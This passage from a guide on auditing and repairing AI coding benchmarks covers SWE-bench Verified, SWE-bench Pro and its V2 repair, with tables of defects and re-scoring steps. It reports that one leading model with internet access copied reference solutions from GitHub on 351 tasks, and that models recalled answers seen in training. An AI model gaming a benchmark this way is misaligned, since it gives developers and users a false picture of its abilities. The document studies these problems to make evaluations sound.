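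Where possible, the builder should therefore test a finding by running an attempt based on it, as Zhang and colleagues did with 70 of their auditor's findings. If the auditor reports that the delivery-log verifier accepts repeated orders, the builder can submit a list with one order repeated. If it reports a leak, the builder can rerun the task without the suspect text. Running code can't settle whether an instruction is ambiguous, so people still have to decide that. In UserSWE, a model checked whether each of the 72 tasks gave agents enough information, but a human curator chose the revisions and decided which tasks to keep.

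## Repairing tasks and reporting the scores

Once a builder has confirmed a defect, they can usually repair it in several ways. Some repairs change only the verifier, so the builder can run the new verifier on agents' earlier attempts. Others change what the agent sees, so agents have to try the task again.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Example from the delivery-log task | Likely effect on the pass rate | Old attempts |
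|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing specification | Say where to save the answer | Rises | Run the agents again |
| Cut a giveaway | Delete "Watch the UTC offset" | Falls | Run the agents again |
| Loosen a check | Accept the orders in any sequence | Rises | Regrade |
| Tighten a check | Reject a list that repeats an order | Falls | Regrade |
| Change the tools | Remove convert_timezone | Falls | Run the agents again |
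| Drop the task | Remove it if nobody can restore the header | Depends on how often agents passed it | Recalculate the average |

Regrading works only if the builder has kept the agents' output files and trajectories as well as their scores.

Tightening a check can easily create a new false failure. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write extra tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that needed repair. A model judge read the tests and concluded that they fixed 10 of the 11. But when Rajan ran the tests, the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result. One of those tests expected Django's escape function to decode HTML, which is the opposite of what it does. After Rajan added an automatic run of the reference solution and let the model try again, 9 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired. The judge still decided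 whether the new tests would catch the wrong code, so even 9 may be too high.

The choice of which tasks to repair can also bias the scores. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, but the verifier wrongly fails each model on five of the tasks it solved, a different five for each. Both score 55. If the builder investigates only A's failures and repairs those five tasks, A rises to 60 and B stays at 55, although the two are equally good.

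*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of CORE-Bench. The team used a language model to search the best agents' trajectories for failures with reasonable answers, passes that used the wrong method, and answers that were already in the supplied files. People then checked every failed task and everything the model had flagged. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems, which is a good reason to repeat an audit when agents improve.

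Most of the unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks described earlier turned out to be credible, even though a task that no agent can solve looks much like a broken one. A builder should therefore drop a task only for a specific fault, such as a line in the verifier that contradicts the instruction, and not for a low pass rate alone.

### Re-scoring the benchmark

After the repairs, the builder can produce comparable scores in five steps:

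1. Freeze the old version and the new one. Each needs a version number and a saved copy of the tasks, the verifier, any judge model's settings and the environment.
2. Run the reference solution and the trivial baselines, such as the do-nothing agent, on every task in the new version. Run the labelled test set too.
3. Replay stored attempts through both verifiers. If the old verifier no longer gives its recorded verdicts, something other than the repair has changed.
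4. Run the agents again on tasks whose instruction, files or tools changed.
5. Report both scores, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction and the number of tasks dropped.

The counts in the last step matter because repairs can offset one another. Suppose an agent passed 70 of 100 tasks in the old version. The new verifier turns four failures into passes and six passes into failures, which leaves 68. The builder then drops ten broken tasks, two of which the agent had passed, so the new score is 66 of 90, or 73.3%. The new checks lowered the score by two points and dropping tasks raised it by about five, but someone who saw only the old and new scores might conclude that the old verifier was too strict.

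Developers also change the set of tasks without announcing a new version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch uses 484 because 16 don't run reliably on its systems. A model that solves 350 of 477 tasks scores 73.4%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 70.0% to 74.6%.

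### The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench includes most of these repairs. Each of its 2,294 original tasks pairs a real bug report with the tests from the project's own fix. Those tests sometimes require things that aren't in the report. In one task, the reported bug is that the library scikit-learn ignores a setting called copy. To pass, an agent has to add a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see.

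OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the report was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either measure or reported as having another major problem. It then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longer ones as possible and choosing the others at random.

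GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain some of that rise, because the share of tasks that would take a developer more than an hour fell from 22% to under 10%. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each difficulty level, and they rose there too. This is good evidence that the screening removed unfair tasks, although OpenAI acknowledges that such a strict rule probably removed sound ones as well.

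The screening was much weaker at catching false passes. Both rated questions were about whether correct work might fail, and a developer who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could report it only in a free-text box.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three coding agents' patches (proposed code changes) that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

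They then generated tests to compare the patches with the reference solution, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. They estimate that weak tests inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found 26 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found far more by generating subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed, then writing new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place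 to fifth.

On 53 tasks, the new tests wrongly required details specific to the reference solution, and the team corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 and the average drop in score from 14.6 points to 11.2. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on the corrections being right.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

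In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem the reviewers reported.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. Since OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362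 tasks it didn't cover may contain more.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference solution or details of the task text from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Better tests can't stop models from recalling answers they saw in training. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

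### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation soon met objections. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described a model-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was lenient tests. Many tasks also had a list of requirements that revealed far more of the reference solution than an agent needed to pass. In one task, the tests required a bug, so a correct "is not one of" operator would fail.

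OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first read the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

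- Agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

In one task, the instruction specifies a line that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two. The engineers and the agents differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate omits any defects in those tasks.

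### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. They count each task once, under the defect that its main edit addresses:

| Defect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction gives away details of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
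| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading set-up or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

After two rounds of repair, the team ran two audits. In the artifact audit, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the failure audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two agent programs, and a model judge decided whether the model or the task had caused each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed.

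Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks. They had to cite the file and line behind each decision, and they found that 45 tasks did not have the reported defect. The instruction had to state any behaviour that a hidden test checked, without describing how the reference solution produced it. The engineers never changed a test to fit an instruction. When only a change to the tests could fix a task, they nearly always dropped the task. This avoided the kind of faulty new tests that Rajan found, but it removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests from the benchmark.

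A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The team released the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Passing is strong evidence that the instruction contains enough information, but it can't show whether the instruction gives too much away, because extra hints would only make the task easier. In the final set, each task's reference solution passes the tests and an empty patch fails them.

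Scores on V2 are much higher than on the old version. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solves 87.2%. The best score OpenAI cited for the old version was 80.3%, with different models and test conditions. Dan and colleagues don't report old and new scores for the same systems, so their results don't show how much of the rise comes from the repairs.

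Repairing the verifier and clarifying an instruction both raised scores. The old verifier sometimes couldn't install its hidden tests because the agent had correctly edited a file that the installation also had to change. This caused 44 failed runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the new verifier causes no such failures. In one task, agents that followed the instruction reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the tests expected "Sample". Once the instruction stated the naming rule, all five systems tested on the task solved it.

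Other changes lowered scores. When one leading model had internet access, it copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The failure audit gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 a small advantage, because a false failure that affected only Gemini, for example, would have been harder to find. The artifact audit and a final review of the whole set probably limited this bias. The top systems are now too close to rank on the full set, so the team also reports results on 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

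### Why estimates of the defect rate differ

The audits' headline percentages measure different things:

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Tasks with a serious flag from any of three reviewers | 1,699 SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Tasks with serious flaws | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Tasks on which new tests rejected a passing patch | 500 Verified tasks | 50.2% |
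| Rajan | Tasks whose tests accepted a deliberately wrong patch | 49 Verified tasks | 28.5% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Broken tasks | 731 Pro tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or dropped | 731 Pro tasks | 65.7% |

The 65.7% is more than double OpenAI's figure for the same benchmark, but it counts every task that needed its own edit. For 223 of the repaired tasks, that edit changed only the grading files, often so that the verifier would run fewer unrelated tests. Some of the faults fixed this way may never have changed a verdict. Both teams flagged 200 tasks, but the match is a coincidence, since Dan and colleagues got their 200 after engineers had already revised hundreds of tasks.

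An audit's results also depend on how thorough it is. UTBoost and SWE-ABS both checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for weak tests, and UTBoost found 26 while SWE-ABS found 251. Rajan's rate rose from 18.4% after a model had one round to write wrong patches to 28.5% after it used the failure logs to try again.

Some audits count attempts instead of tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve used a model judge to check attempts at 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. By its count, the verifiers accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, on which it found almost no grading errors, so an independent check would be useful. Even if the figures are right, they can't be compared with the share of tasks that are broken, because a flawed task's verifier may still grade most attempts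 correctly.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which one to cite. They gave twelve well-known benchmark papers a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five kinds of information: the benchmark's version and grader, the agent's set-up, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures.

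The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None identified its environment by a checksum, so a reader who downloads the environment later may get a different one. Only the AgentBench paper gave a full count of failures by type.

One person scored the papers in a single pass, and twelve papers are too few to represent the field. The audit also didn't cover whether papers reported their verifiers' error rates. But replaying old attempts requires the details missing from the twelve papers.

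Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, leakage checks, requirements that the tests assume but don't state, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For the delivery-log task, a useful entry might look like this (the results are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
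| Claim | The agent must notice that the two logs use different clocks, convert the times and list the 12 early complaints |
| Checks run | The reference solution passes and the do-nothing agent fails; 18 of 20 runs pass with the insight and 3 of 20 without it; two people searched the prompt, tools and files for leaks |
| Verifier errors | Accepted 38 of 40 correct attempts (95% interval 83% to 99%) and rejected 40 of 40 wrong ones (91% to 100%) |
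| Known defects | The verifier can't detect a copied answer |
| Version history | 1.1 removed convert_timezone, so the agents ran again; 1.2 accepts orders in any sequence, and regrading turned three failures into passes |

The counts behind the error rates let readers correct the benchmark's score and calculate how uncertain the correction is. The version history shows that scores from before and after version 1.1 aren't comparable, while version 1.2 affects only the grading.

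Publishing the claim reveals the insight, so a future model could learn it in training. OpenAI suggests password protection for published benchmarks, and a builder could protect the claims the same way while keeping the error rates, known defects and version history public.
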